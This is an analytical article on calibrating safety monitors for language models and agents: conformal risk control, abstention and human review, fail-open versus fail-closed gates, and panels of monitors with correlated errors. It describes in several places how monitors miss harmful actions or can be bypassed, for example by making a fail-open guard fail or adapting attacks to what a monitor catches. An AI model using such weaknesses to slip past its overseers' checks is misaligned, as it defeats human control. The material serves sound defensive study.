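*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal risk control and a high-probability bound similar in strength to Learn then Test. The monitor scores an answer for safety while a model is still writing it, and raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below the threshold. The whole answer counts as one case, so the bound covers false alarms at any step. Both methods kept the false-alarm rate within its limit on mathematics problems and two sets of harmful exchanges.

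However, a limit on false alarms does not limit misses. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers on one collection, using a scoring model trained for that data, but fewer than 80% on the other, using the general-purpose guard Llama Guard. Results also depended on the score in the mathematics tests. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when a dedicated model supplied the score, but only about half when it came from the answering model's own token probabilities. A poor monitor can still stay within the false-alarm limit, but it misses more. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that such methods control the risk however poor the underlying model is.

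*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps. One model scores the risk of each proposed action, such as a tap or a swipe. A gate runs actions that score at or below a threshold, τ, and passes the rest to another model, which recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping. With a risk limit of 5%, the method set τ at 0.952. On 1,075 held-out cases, the gate ran 89.95% of the actions. Harmful actions that it ran made up 2.42% of all cases.

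The chosen threshold met the target but looks worse when compared with a stricter fixed one. At a τ of 0.5, the gate ran 85.77% of the actions, and the share of harmful executions was 0.56%. These percentages imply that raising τ to 0.952 released about 45 more actions, of which about 20 were harmful. By the cost rule, that is worthwhile only if wrongly stopping a harmless action is at least 80% as bad as running a harmful one, which is hard to defend for payments and permissions. Because the method is designed to use as much of the 5% as it can, it would be a mistake to treat 5% as a safety standard without checking whether the last few releases are worthwhile.

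CORA's bound doesn't limit false alarms either. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, the system caught 76.47% of the harmful cases and flagged 53.92% of the harmless ones. On the team's own set of 150 ordinary phone tasks, it passed only 0.42% of steps to the second model.

### A bound that allows everything

Feng and colleagues say a 1% limit means that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the gate stops. The difference was small in their test because the gate ran most actions. The harmful actions it ran made up 2.42% of all proposed actions and about 2.7% of executed ones. When harms are rare, dividing by all proposed actions can make the bound meaningless.

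Suppose PocketOS calibrates its gate this way on the 10,000 calls of the hypothetical month, with a limit of 1%. If the gate lets every call run, the formula gives (20 + 1) / 10,001, or 0.21%, which is well within the limit. Conformal risk control therefore sets the threshold to let every call run, and the guarantee still holds even though all 20 harmful calls go through.

PocketOS should instead calibrate on harmful calls alone, so that the limit applies to the miss rate. A 1% limit on the miss rate needs about 100 harmful calls. The original formula could give the same protection if the limit were lowered to 0.002% of all calls, but that would take about 50,000 labelled calls, of which about 100 would be harmful. The guarantee is limited by the number of harmful examples, and adding harmless ones doesn't help.

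An overall limit can also hide failures in a small but dangerous group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied the separate fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and the body of an email. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the total. If all the violations fall in those fields, an overall limit of 1% allows a violation rate of about 8% there (1% / 0.12). In one test, a gate with an overall limit of 10% had an actual violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked field of this kind. If deletions were 2% of an agent's calls, a 1% limit over all calls would permit harm in half of the deletions.

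Rahman and colleagues give each kind of field its own threshold and limit. With a 1% limit for the destination fields, the measured violation rate was between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models. However, their measure of how much harmless work still got done fell to between 9.4% and 14.9%, even with a score that had access to the attacker's text. For fields holding credentials, they had at most 22 calibration cases at a time, too few to certify a 1% limit, so they pooled these with other high-risk fields. An operator who wants a separate guarantee for each irreversible action will face the same shortage.

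### Averages and changing conditions

The guarantee of conformal risk control is an average over both the next case and the random choice of calibration cases (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An operator collects only one calibration set, and if it happens to contain unusually easy cases, the gate may exceed its limit for as long as the threshold stays in place. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract limits errors on its own patients' cases. The hospital can't tell from a guarantee that holds on average over many hospitals whether it is within its own limit.

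Learn then Test is better here because it limits the share of calibration sets that lead to a bad threshold. With a δ of 5%, up to 50 of 1,000 operators who follow the procedure correctly could still get a threshold that breaks their limit.

Both methods also assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases, and this assumption fails easily. When Brom and Weigang tested thresholds on newly collected items, even those set with Learn then Test failed to meet the guarantee in two of six cases. A threshold they calibrated in English to guarantee 95% accuracy achieved it in only 8 of 51 other language versions, and ordinary typing errors were enough to invalidate a guarantee calibrated on clean text. When Kotte moved thresholds between datasets on which the model's error rate was above the limit, 14 of 16 transfers failed to keep errors within the limit.

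Gao found a similar problem with a monitor that reads an agent's internal activations to predict whether it will follow planted instructions. The monitor ranked cases well, scoring the unsafe attempt above the safe one in about 92% of pairs. But thresholds meant to produce 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases, and at the setting meant for 5%, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and therefore treats the result as insufficiently supported, but missing all 38 is still a clear reason not to choose a monitor by its ranking alone.

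Conditions for an agent's gate also change when the company updates the agent or adds a tool, and the limit is unproven until the operator recalibrates. An attacker who learns what the monitor catches will change tactics too, and old calibration cases can't represent attacks nobody has tried.

### What one threshold does to specialists

A threshold can work well for the average user and badly for a particular group. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained to stop a model from giving out information about chemical weapons. An early prototype, which covered a broader range of weapons, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the later version, the team chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms low on two general collections of prompts. With the classifiers, the model refused more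 than 95% of the test attacks, compared with 14% without them. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points.

The false-alarm rate on harmless chemistry questions rose with difficulty, from 1.50% on the chemistry part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, to 26.05% on the chemistry part of GPQA, which has much harder, graduate-level questions. If the errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions like those in MMLU would have a 14% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, while a chemist who asked ten like those in GPQA would have a 95% chance.

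A chemist who is refused an answer is inconvenienced but can look elsewhere. If the platform suspended accounts after several refusals at the same threshold, most of the suspended users would be chemists, even though the overall false-alarm rate would still look excellent. The platform could set a more permissive threshold for advanced chemistry, but that would also let through more of the dangerous requests the classifiers are meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers worked better, generally raising fewer false alarms on these questions at the same level of protection against attacks.

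## When should the monitor decline to decide, and who decides then?

A monitor can also abstain by returning "undecided" and leaving the case for someone else to settle. Abstaining delays the decision and takes a reviewer's time, so it is worthwhile only in some cases. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out the rule for when character-reading machines should abstain, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the cost-based version to Chow's 1970 paper.

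### Chow's rule

Chow's rule adds a third option to the cost comparison that sets the threshold. Besides enforcing, which costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, and doing nothing, which costs p × C_M, the gate can ask for a review. A review costs C_R whatever p is, as long as the reviewer is always right. Review is therefore the cheapest option when

C_R / C_M < p < 1 − C_R / C_FA

If either error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.2, the gate should do nothing when p is below 0.2, enforce when p is above 0.8, and send the case to review when p is in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter outside the review band, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The scores therefore need to be accurate mainly near the two limits.

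The next table applies the rule to two of the invented cost ratios used earlier for thresholds, with an invented cost of review.

| Consequence | False alarm | Miss | Review | Do nothing | Review | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an ordinary shell command | 1 | 200 | 0.5 | Below 0.25% | 0.25% to 50% | Above 50% |
| Erase an account | 50 | 1 | 0.2 | Below 20% | 20% to 99.6% | Above 99.6% |

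Without a reviewer, the gate would block a command at 0.5% and erase an account at 98%. With a reviewer, a person decides the cases on either side of each threshold.

The band disappears if review is too expensive. It exists only when

C_R < (C_FA × C_M) / (C_FA + C_M)

For the shell command, the right-hand side is just under 1, the loss from a needless retry. If interrupting the user is worse than making the agent try again, the gate should block without ever asking the user. Auto mode handles most denials roughly this way.

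### What abstention can gain

A monitor that abstains can be measured by its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides itself, and its selective error, which is the share of those decided cases that it gets wrong. Lowering coverage should reduce selective error, but by how much depends on whether the monitor abstains on the cases it would have got wrong.

Suppose a monitor would be right in 90% of cases if it had to decide them all.

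| Coverage | Selective error, perfect ranking | Selective error, random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |

If confidence ranks a monitor's verdicts perfectly, every wrong verdict has lower confidence than every right one, so abstaining on 10% of cases removes all the errors. If the ranking is random, abstaining only creates work for reviewers. Real monitors usually fall in between. In Hu's Safety-Flag tests, deciding only the more confident half of the cases helped Qwen2.5-32B far more than OLMo, although a perfect ranking would have eliminated both models' errors.

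Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that calibration can't close this gap if it rescales the scores without changing their order. The same cases stay above the cut at each level of coverage, so the selective error stays the same. In their tests on images, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap to a perfect ranking almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging can reorder the cases. An operator who applies Chow's rule therefore needs calibration to set the limits correctly and a good ranking to send reviewers the cases the monitor is most likely to get wrong.

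Rabanser and Papernot also found that abstention works less well when the inputs change. As they distorted the images more heavily, the classifiers made more high-confidence errors, which abstention doesn't pass to a reviewer. A monitor facing a new tool or a new kind of abuse may need to abstain more often, but its scores may not show this.

As with an overall risk limit, a single figure for all cases can hide errors on the harmful ones. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, found this problem in software that accepts a passport photo, rejects it or asks for another. For each of 14 requirements, their method kept a set of plausible answers and asked for a new photo when the set contained both "compliant" and "violation". The sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time overall, as intended,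 but only 37% of the time for actual violations of one requirement. Setting separate limits for compliant photos and violations raised the average for violations to 89–92% on every requirement. The photos were synthetic and the classifiers simple, but a language model monitor with few harmful calibration cases faces the same risk.

### Guaranteed agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had language models judge which of two texts people would prefer. The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold with the same kind of step-by-step test as Learn then Test, using 500 labelled calibration cases. This guarantees that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the verdicts the judge gives agree with the human majority at the promised rate, provided that new cases come from the same source as the calibration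 cases.

To get a better ranking, the team replaced the model's raw probability with the average from a simulated panel. They prompted the model five times, each time with five example judgements from a different human annotator. For GPT-4 on a set of chat answers, this cut the calibration error from 21.7% to 9.5%. It also raised, from 64% to 72%, the chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one. A cheap model judged each case first, and the system passed the case to a stronger model if the first model's confidence was too low. If the strongest model's confidence was also too low, the system abstained.

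On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the team compared this system with simpler methods over 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted to observed agreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models in sequence, tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

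The system had to leave 44% of the cases undecided to reach the target reliably. On real chat conversations, it covered 63.2% of cases at a target of 85% and close to 80% at a target of 80%. The fitted threshold in the third row met the target less than half the time. Its coverage was about the same as the full system's, so testing the threshold reduced coverage only a little here.

People also found the undecided cases harder. Among human annotators, 90.2% sided with the majority on the cases the system decided, but only 81.5% did on the cases it left undecided. One reviewer's opinion may therefore be a weak basis for a permanent sanction in an undecided case. When violations are rare, a monitor could meet the agreement target by allowing everything.

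### Looking for evidence before abstaining

A monitor may be unsure only because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a model judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, the software searches the web, gives the model the top three results and has it judge again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, the model abstains.

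The team took 2,000 questions from each of four collections, split them randomly in half for calibration and testing, and repeated this 100 times. They chose the thresholds to keep the share of wrong verdicts among those given below a set limit, with 95% confidence. With a limit of 20%, searching raised the coverage of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 7% to 82% on a collection of real search questions. A small Llama model went from 40% to 85% on questions that require combining several facts. When the same judges assessed answers from a much larger model, coverage with searching was only 47% and 27%.

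Searching made the model less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, so the second reading needs its own threshold. Under a strict limit of 5%, the model decided only 0% to 2% of cases in the two hardest collections, even with searching.

The average error stayed within its limit in every configuration, and also when the researchers repeated the searches on two collections three months later and got largely different pages. The proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main method tries many pairs and picks the best one. The researchers also tested a stricter version that corrects for this selection. They didn't include human reviewers, so the study doesn't show how well people would settle the remaining cases.

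For a command that deletes a volume, querying the host for the volume's contents serves the same purpose as a web search and takes far less time than a review.

### A router that learns when the model is wrong

Bachar and colleagues gave a moderation model four labels: "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". They propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with an unclear definition to revise the policy. If a rule doesn't say whether a war photograph counts as violent content, adding reviewers will only produce more inconsistent answers.

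The team trained a small statistical model, the router, to predict whether each of the monitor's verdicts was right. The router used the token probabilities, the monitor's stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" labels. Verdicts that it predicted were likely to be wrong went to a person for review. The team treated a review as 0.64 times as bad as an undetected error.

On a public set of 1,680 English texts, the best simple confidence rule for gpt-4o-mini sent 331 cases to people and had an expected cost of $132. By the team's own measure, this was worse than trusting the model every time without review, which would have cost $127. The router sent 148 cases to people and had an expected cost of $38, 71% less than the simple rule.

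The dollar figures make review look cheaper than it is. The formula charges only for errors that get through, but it also subtracts the value of every error that review catches, so review is credited twice for each caught error. With 150 errors in the test set, the $127 implies about $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review. At that price, the router's 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. If each error counts once, the router's total is roughly $120 and the simple rule's is more than $200. The router is still much cheaper than the simple rule, but only slightly cheaper than trusting the model.

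Under Chow's rule, if a review is 0.64 times as bad as an error, it is worthwhile only when the model's verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong, and few verdicts are that unreliable. Asking a user to confirm the deletion of a live database is a tiny inconvenience compared with the possible damage, so review is worthwhile at a much lower level of doubt.

The results were weaker on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. By the team's measure, the router cut the cost for gpt-4o-mini from $37 to $22, but for Qwen3-14B it only matched the simple rule at $36. For Qwen3-32B, the router cost $47, compared with $42 for trusting the model throughout. Operators should therefore compare any router with trusting the model throughout, using their own cases and model.

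### Who should receive the case?

The right recipient is whoever has what the monitor lacks.

| Why the monitor is undecided | Who can settle it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Code that looks it up | Does the volume hold live data? |
| The case needs more careful analysis | A stronger model | What would this long script delete? |
| The user's wishes are unclear | The user | Does "clean up" include the old backups? |
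| The case needs expert knowledge | A specialist | Is this chemistry question routine for the field? |
| The policy is unclear | The policy's author, with a specialist deciding meanwhile | Is a war photograph violent content? |

A stronger model can decide quickly and without fatigue. In one test at a target of 80% agreement, Jung and colleagues' sequence of models cost about a fifth as much as sending everything to GPT-4. But a stronger model has no more information about the user's wishes than the monitor does. The user knows those wishes best but may not know what a command will do. PocketOS's founder could have said immediately that nobody had asked for a deletion, but might not have known that the volume also held the backups. When the verdict concerns the user's own conduct, someone else has to decide, because the user has a stake in the answer.

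Some decisions should go to a person even if the monitor is confident. In Claude Code, a user or administrator can write an "ask" rule for a particular tool, and according to Anthropic, the rule still forces a prompt in auto mode. This suits rare, irreversible actions, where interrupting the user is a small problem compared with wrongly allowing a harmful action.

### How well do people catch dangerous commands?

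Chow's rule assumes a perfect reviewer, but people who answer permission prompts are far from perfect. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

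The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. Auto mode missed the other 116, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. If these testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the catch rate would have risen by about half a percentage point.

The share of the dangerous commands that people stopped also fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

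There are good reasons to doubt that the exact figures apply elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a live system. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and it was obviously dangerous, whereas the danger of real ones often depends on context. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Some of the decline may also be a selection effect, if testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

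Data from real sessions suggest the same thing. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

A reviewer this weak changes the result of Chow's rule. If the reviewer misses a share m of harmful cases and refuses no harmless ones, a review costs C_R + p × m × C_M. For the shell command in the first table and a reviewer who misses 86.4% of harmful cases, review is better than letting the command run only when p is above 1.8%, and better than blocking it only when p is below 0.3%. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so the gate should never send the command for review. With these costs, review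 is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least half of the dangerous commands.

### Making human review work better

The testers had to respond to a stream of mostly routine prompts, which is a different task from reviewing only undecided cases. If the gate left 100 of PocketOS's 10,000 monthly calls undecided and 5 of those were harmful, one prompt in 20 would deserve a refusal, compared with one in 500 if the user had to approve every call. The 13.6% therefore doesn't tell us how well people would handle a short list of doubtful cases, and nobody should assume a much higher figure without measuring it.

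How carefully people review a request also seems to depend on what they are shown. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Some of those users surely wanted a different approach and weren't worried about safety, but the rejections show that people read plans. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, whereas a single command is often hard to understand without context.

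When the monitor cannot decide, the prompt asking a person to decide should state the action's consequence and the missing fact, for example: "This deletes volume X. I could not establish whether it holds live data." For an irreversible action, the gate can also require the person to type the volume's name, which is harder to do out of habit than clicking a button.

An operator can measure the result using the method from Anthropic's study, occasionally putting a known dangerous case into the queue without connecting it to any real action. The share of these cases that reviewers refuse gives a value for m. Including known harmless cases shows how often reviewers refuse good work.

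### When no verdict arrives

The gate should record "undecided", which is a valid verdict about a case, separately from failures of the monitor, such as a timeout, a refusal to answer or a malformed answer. A reviewer can settle a doubtful case, but an overloaded server needs a retry or a repair. If the gate sent both to reviewers, an outage would flood them with thousands of ordinary cases. Counting failures as violations would be worse, because it could lead to sanctions against users who had done nothing wrong.

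Anthropic's *Error reference* distinguishes three failures of auto mode's monitor:

| Failure | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The monitor's model is overloaded | Doesn't approve the action, and tells the agent to wait and retry |
| The gate can't read the answer | Blocks the action, though a retry usually succeeds |
| The conversation is too long for the monitor | Asks the user, or ends an unattended run because a retry can't succeed |

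In all three cases, the agent can still do work that never needed a verdict, which makes failing closed easier to tolerate.

Some products fail open instead. Grafana Labs' *Set up guards* describes checks that a company can run on each request before it reaches a language model. By default, the client waits up to five seconds for an answer, and the request goes ahead if the guard service is unreachable. Customers can change the time limit or make the guards fail closed. Failing open keeps an application running when its guard breaks, which is reasonable for a check that only improves quality. But the same service also handles rules that block named tools, such as one that deletes files. Those rules would also stop working during an outage, although they need no language model, so any that must always hold should run in local code.

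The cost rule gives a starting point for choosing between failing open and failing closed. Without a verdict, the best estimate of p is the base rate, 0.2%. This is below the 0.5% threshold for an ordinary shell command, so failing open would be slightly better on average. It is well above the 0.01% threshold for deleting a live database, so the gate should fail closed there. It is far below the 98% needed to erase an account, so a missing verdict should never lead to erasure.

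This estimate assumes that the monitor fails equally often on harmless and harmful cases, which is doubtful. A safety filter may reject a case because of its dangerous content, and a very long or unusual session may be both harder to judge and riskier. If harmful commands were only two and a half times as common among the failures as elsewhere, the shell command would reach its threshold too. Failing open also lets anyone who can make the monitor fail get past it. Failing closed is the better default for actions with lasting effects.

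The more often the monitor fails, the more harmless calls a gate blocks by failing closed. Bachar and colleagues got malformed answers to fewer than 2% of their requests and retried those requests up to three times. Suppose 2% of PocketOS's 10,000 calls received no valid verdict and the gate didn't retry. Failing closed would block about 200 harmless calls, five times as many as auto mode's false-alarm rate would. Failing open would let through about one extra harmful call every three months. Retrying removes most scattered failures, so the choice matters less. It doesn't help in an outage, when no call gets a verdict and a gate that fails open lets every harmful call through.

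### Reviewer capacity

The number of cases people can review limits how often a monitor can abstain. Suppose a platform has a million cases a day and 50 reviewers who can each assess 200 of them. The reviewers can handle 10,000 cases a day, so the monitor can abstain on at most 1%.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that the best rule under a cap on abstentions like this one is also the best rule for some fixed penalty per abstention. A platform can therefore raise C_R, the penalty in Chow's rule, until the expected number of reviews fits its staff. In the account example, raising C_R from 0.2 to 0.6 narrows the review band from 20–99.6% to 60–98.8%. The platform then leaves more doubtful accounts open and erases a few more, all without review.

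Review is most valuable for cases near the score at which the gate would switch actions, which may be far from 50%. A review saves the smaller of p × C_M and (1 − p) × C_FA, minus its own cost. For account erasure, this saving is greatest at 98%, where the gate would otherwise switch from leaving the account open to erasing it. If reviewers are scarce, the platform should give them the cases near that threshold first.

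Judging many rules separately can quickly use up review capacity. In Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova's tests, the method with separate limits for violations was undecided on about 10% of individual requirements. If these undecided results were independent, 79% of photos would have at least one among the 14 requirements. When the researchers required a joint guarantee for all 14, the system sent back nearly every photo. Ordinary abstention rules, including a version of Chow's, wrongly flagged fewer compliant photos at similar retake rates, but they did not provide the guarantee for violations. A monitor that can abstain on each of twenty policy rules could similarly overwhelm its reviewers, even if it rarely abstains on any one rule.

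Review capacity also has to allow for busy days and careful reading. If 10,400 cases arrive each day and reviewers can handle 10,000, the backlog reaches a full day's work after 25 days. Telling reviewers to go faster would shorten the queue but probably lower their catch rate. The gate needs a time limit for each kind of case and a default action when that limit expires. It should refuse the deletion, leave the account open, and move a credible threat of violence to the front of the queue.

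## Do several monitors decide better than one?

An operator can put the same case to several monitors and combine their verdicts, so that one may catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the verdicts and on how often the monitors make the same mistakes.

### Three rules for three monitors

Suppose three monitors each flag 1% of harmless cases and miss 10% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. If any one monitor can block a case, a harmful case gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. But the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97%, because each harmless case has three chances to be flagged.

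If all three must agree before the gate blocks, a false alarm needs three simultaneous errors (0.01³ = 0.0001%), while a single miss lets a harmful case through (1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%). A majority is wrong when at least two monitors are wrong:

misses: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

false alarms: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%

The last three columns of the table show the total harm from both kinds of error across 10,000 cases, 20 of them harmful, using the invented harm values from the discussion of thresholds. For accounts, "block" means erasing the account.

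| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Harm: shell commands | Harm: live database deletions | Harm: account erasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 10% | 500 | 20,100 | 4,992 |
| Any may block | 2.97% | 0.1% | 300 | 496 | 14,820 |
| Majority | 0.03% | 2.8% | 115 | 5,603 | 149 |
| All must agree | 0.0001% | 27.1% | 1,084 | 54,200 | 6 |

The best voting rule depends on the consequences of a mistake. Any single monitor should be able to block an irreversible action, but an irreversible sanction should require all monitors to agree. A majority vote works best for ordinary shell commands, where neither wrongly allowing nor wrongly blocking the command is extremely harmful.

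A panel also needs a rule for members that return no verdict. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which labels model replies by a majority vote of seven safety judges, leaves a failed judge out of the count. That is reasonable for labelling data. But if a platform required all monitors to agree before erasing an account, and left failed monitors out of the count, an outage could let one monitor erase accounts alone. As with a single monitor, a missing verdict should count against erasing an account and in favour of holding a deletion command.

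Missing verdicts can matter more than the choice of rule for combining them. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked whether other models' output was valid. Majority voting's largest error across six sets of outputs was 14.8%, and it fell to 4.8% once the researchers filled in most of the missing verdicts. Letting any four of the 14 models reject an output reduced it further, to 2.8%.

### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

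The table assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that judge the same input. If they err with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both err) = e₁ × e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

A correlation of 0 removes the second term and leaves the formula for independent monitors. With a correlation of 1, two equally accurate monitors always make their errors together. The next table applies the formula to two of the monitors above, using a correlation of 0.391, the average in one study of nine language models.

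| Rule | Error | Independent | Correlation 0.391 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either may block | False alarms | 1.99% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Either may block | Misses | 1% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Both must agree | False alarms | 0.01% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Both must agree | Misses | 19% | 15.5% | 10% |

When the monitors' errors are correlated, both rules perform more like a single monitor. The effect is most harmful when the operator relies on the monitors rarely making the same mistake. Suppose a platform erases accounts only when both monitors agree. If it assumed their errors were independent, it would expect to erase one of every 10,000 harmless accounts, but it would actually erase about 40. The operator should measure the correlation separately on harmless and harmful cases, because two monitors may raise the same false alarms but miss different harmful cases.

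If any of three monitors can block an action and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, their combined rate could be anywhere between 1% and 3%, depending on how often their false alarms coincide. Without measuring that overlap, an operator could guarantee 1% for the panel only by holding each monitor to a third of a percent, and each would then miss more of the cases it should catch. In a test reported in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair detected 48, and a third classifier added no detections. The test didn't tighten the individual thresholds, so the pair's two extra detections may come partly from raising more alarms.

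Safeguards that run one after another can do worse than any such calculation suggests, because one may alter the text that the next one reads. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, any of which could cause a refusal. Based on measurements of each safeguard separately, the stack should have refused 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The correlation of 0.391 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the correct answer was the most common one among 100 human annotators. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong, averaged the correlation over all pairs of models, and used a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of votes:

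effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if their errors had been independent. An operator who treats a unanimous verdict as nearly certain would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of error, although disagreement is still a useful reason to abstain.

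The obvious remedies helped little. Models from different companies shared only slightly fewer errors than models from the same company, and each of the three most correlated pairs came from two different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates that an algorithm estimated from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

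Two studies from September 2026 reach similar conclusions with other panels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two replies was better. One panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Another panel had three frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These were far more accurate, each being right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. By the formula, this panel was equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

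Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be, and can even rise as accuracy falls. In an artificial test where a subgroup of judges shared a bias toward wrong answers, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which implied 6.0 effective votes instead of 3.4, but majority verdicts became less reliable. The average correlation can therefore be low even when a few monitors fail together on one kind of case.

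Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used sentence tasks like Kohli's and found 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes in a panel of 32 models. Because people disagree about many of these items, the researchers also estimated how many randomly chosen annotators would reproduce the full spread of human answers as well as the panel did. It took 2.3 to 3.8 annotators, depending on the task. They project that adding unlimited similar models would raise those numbers by at most about 6%.

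Most of these tasks have little to do with monitoring, so the correlations may not carry over to it. The data closest to monitoring in the three studies come from reply pairs in a safety dataset, on which Hossain and colleagues' three frontier models had an error correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the 71% that the models averaged individually.

### Panels of safety monitors

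*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested this more directly by having 24 open models look for flaws planted in short programs. The models came from nine lineages, or groups with a common origin in training. Jha scored each monitor by the share of flawed programs it caught, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 10%, so a random monitor would score 0.05 and a perfect one 1. Panels averaged the scores their members gave each program instead of counting votes.

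The best single monitor scored 0.803 and the best pair 0.808, a difference Jha attributes to picking the best of many pairs on the test data. When Jha chose panels on one set of attacks and tested them on another, the best single monitor scored 0.733 and the best panel of three 0.723. Choosing members only for their disagreement lowered the score to 0.068, barely above chance, because this favors weak monitors, which each make different mistakes, over competent ones, which agree because they find the same real flaws.

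Adding a monitor from another lineage didn't measurably help either, although the experiment was too small to rule out a slight benefit. By contrast, changing only the prompt of one model moved its score from 0.069 to 0.228. All the monitors had at most 32 billion parameters, and the task was a single short program, so the result may not hold for frontier models monitoring a long agent session.

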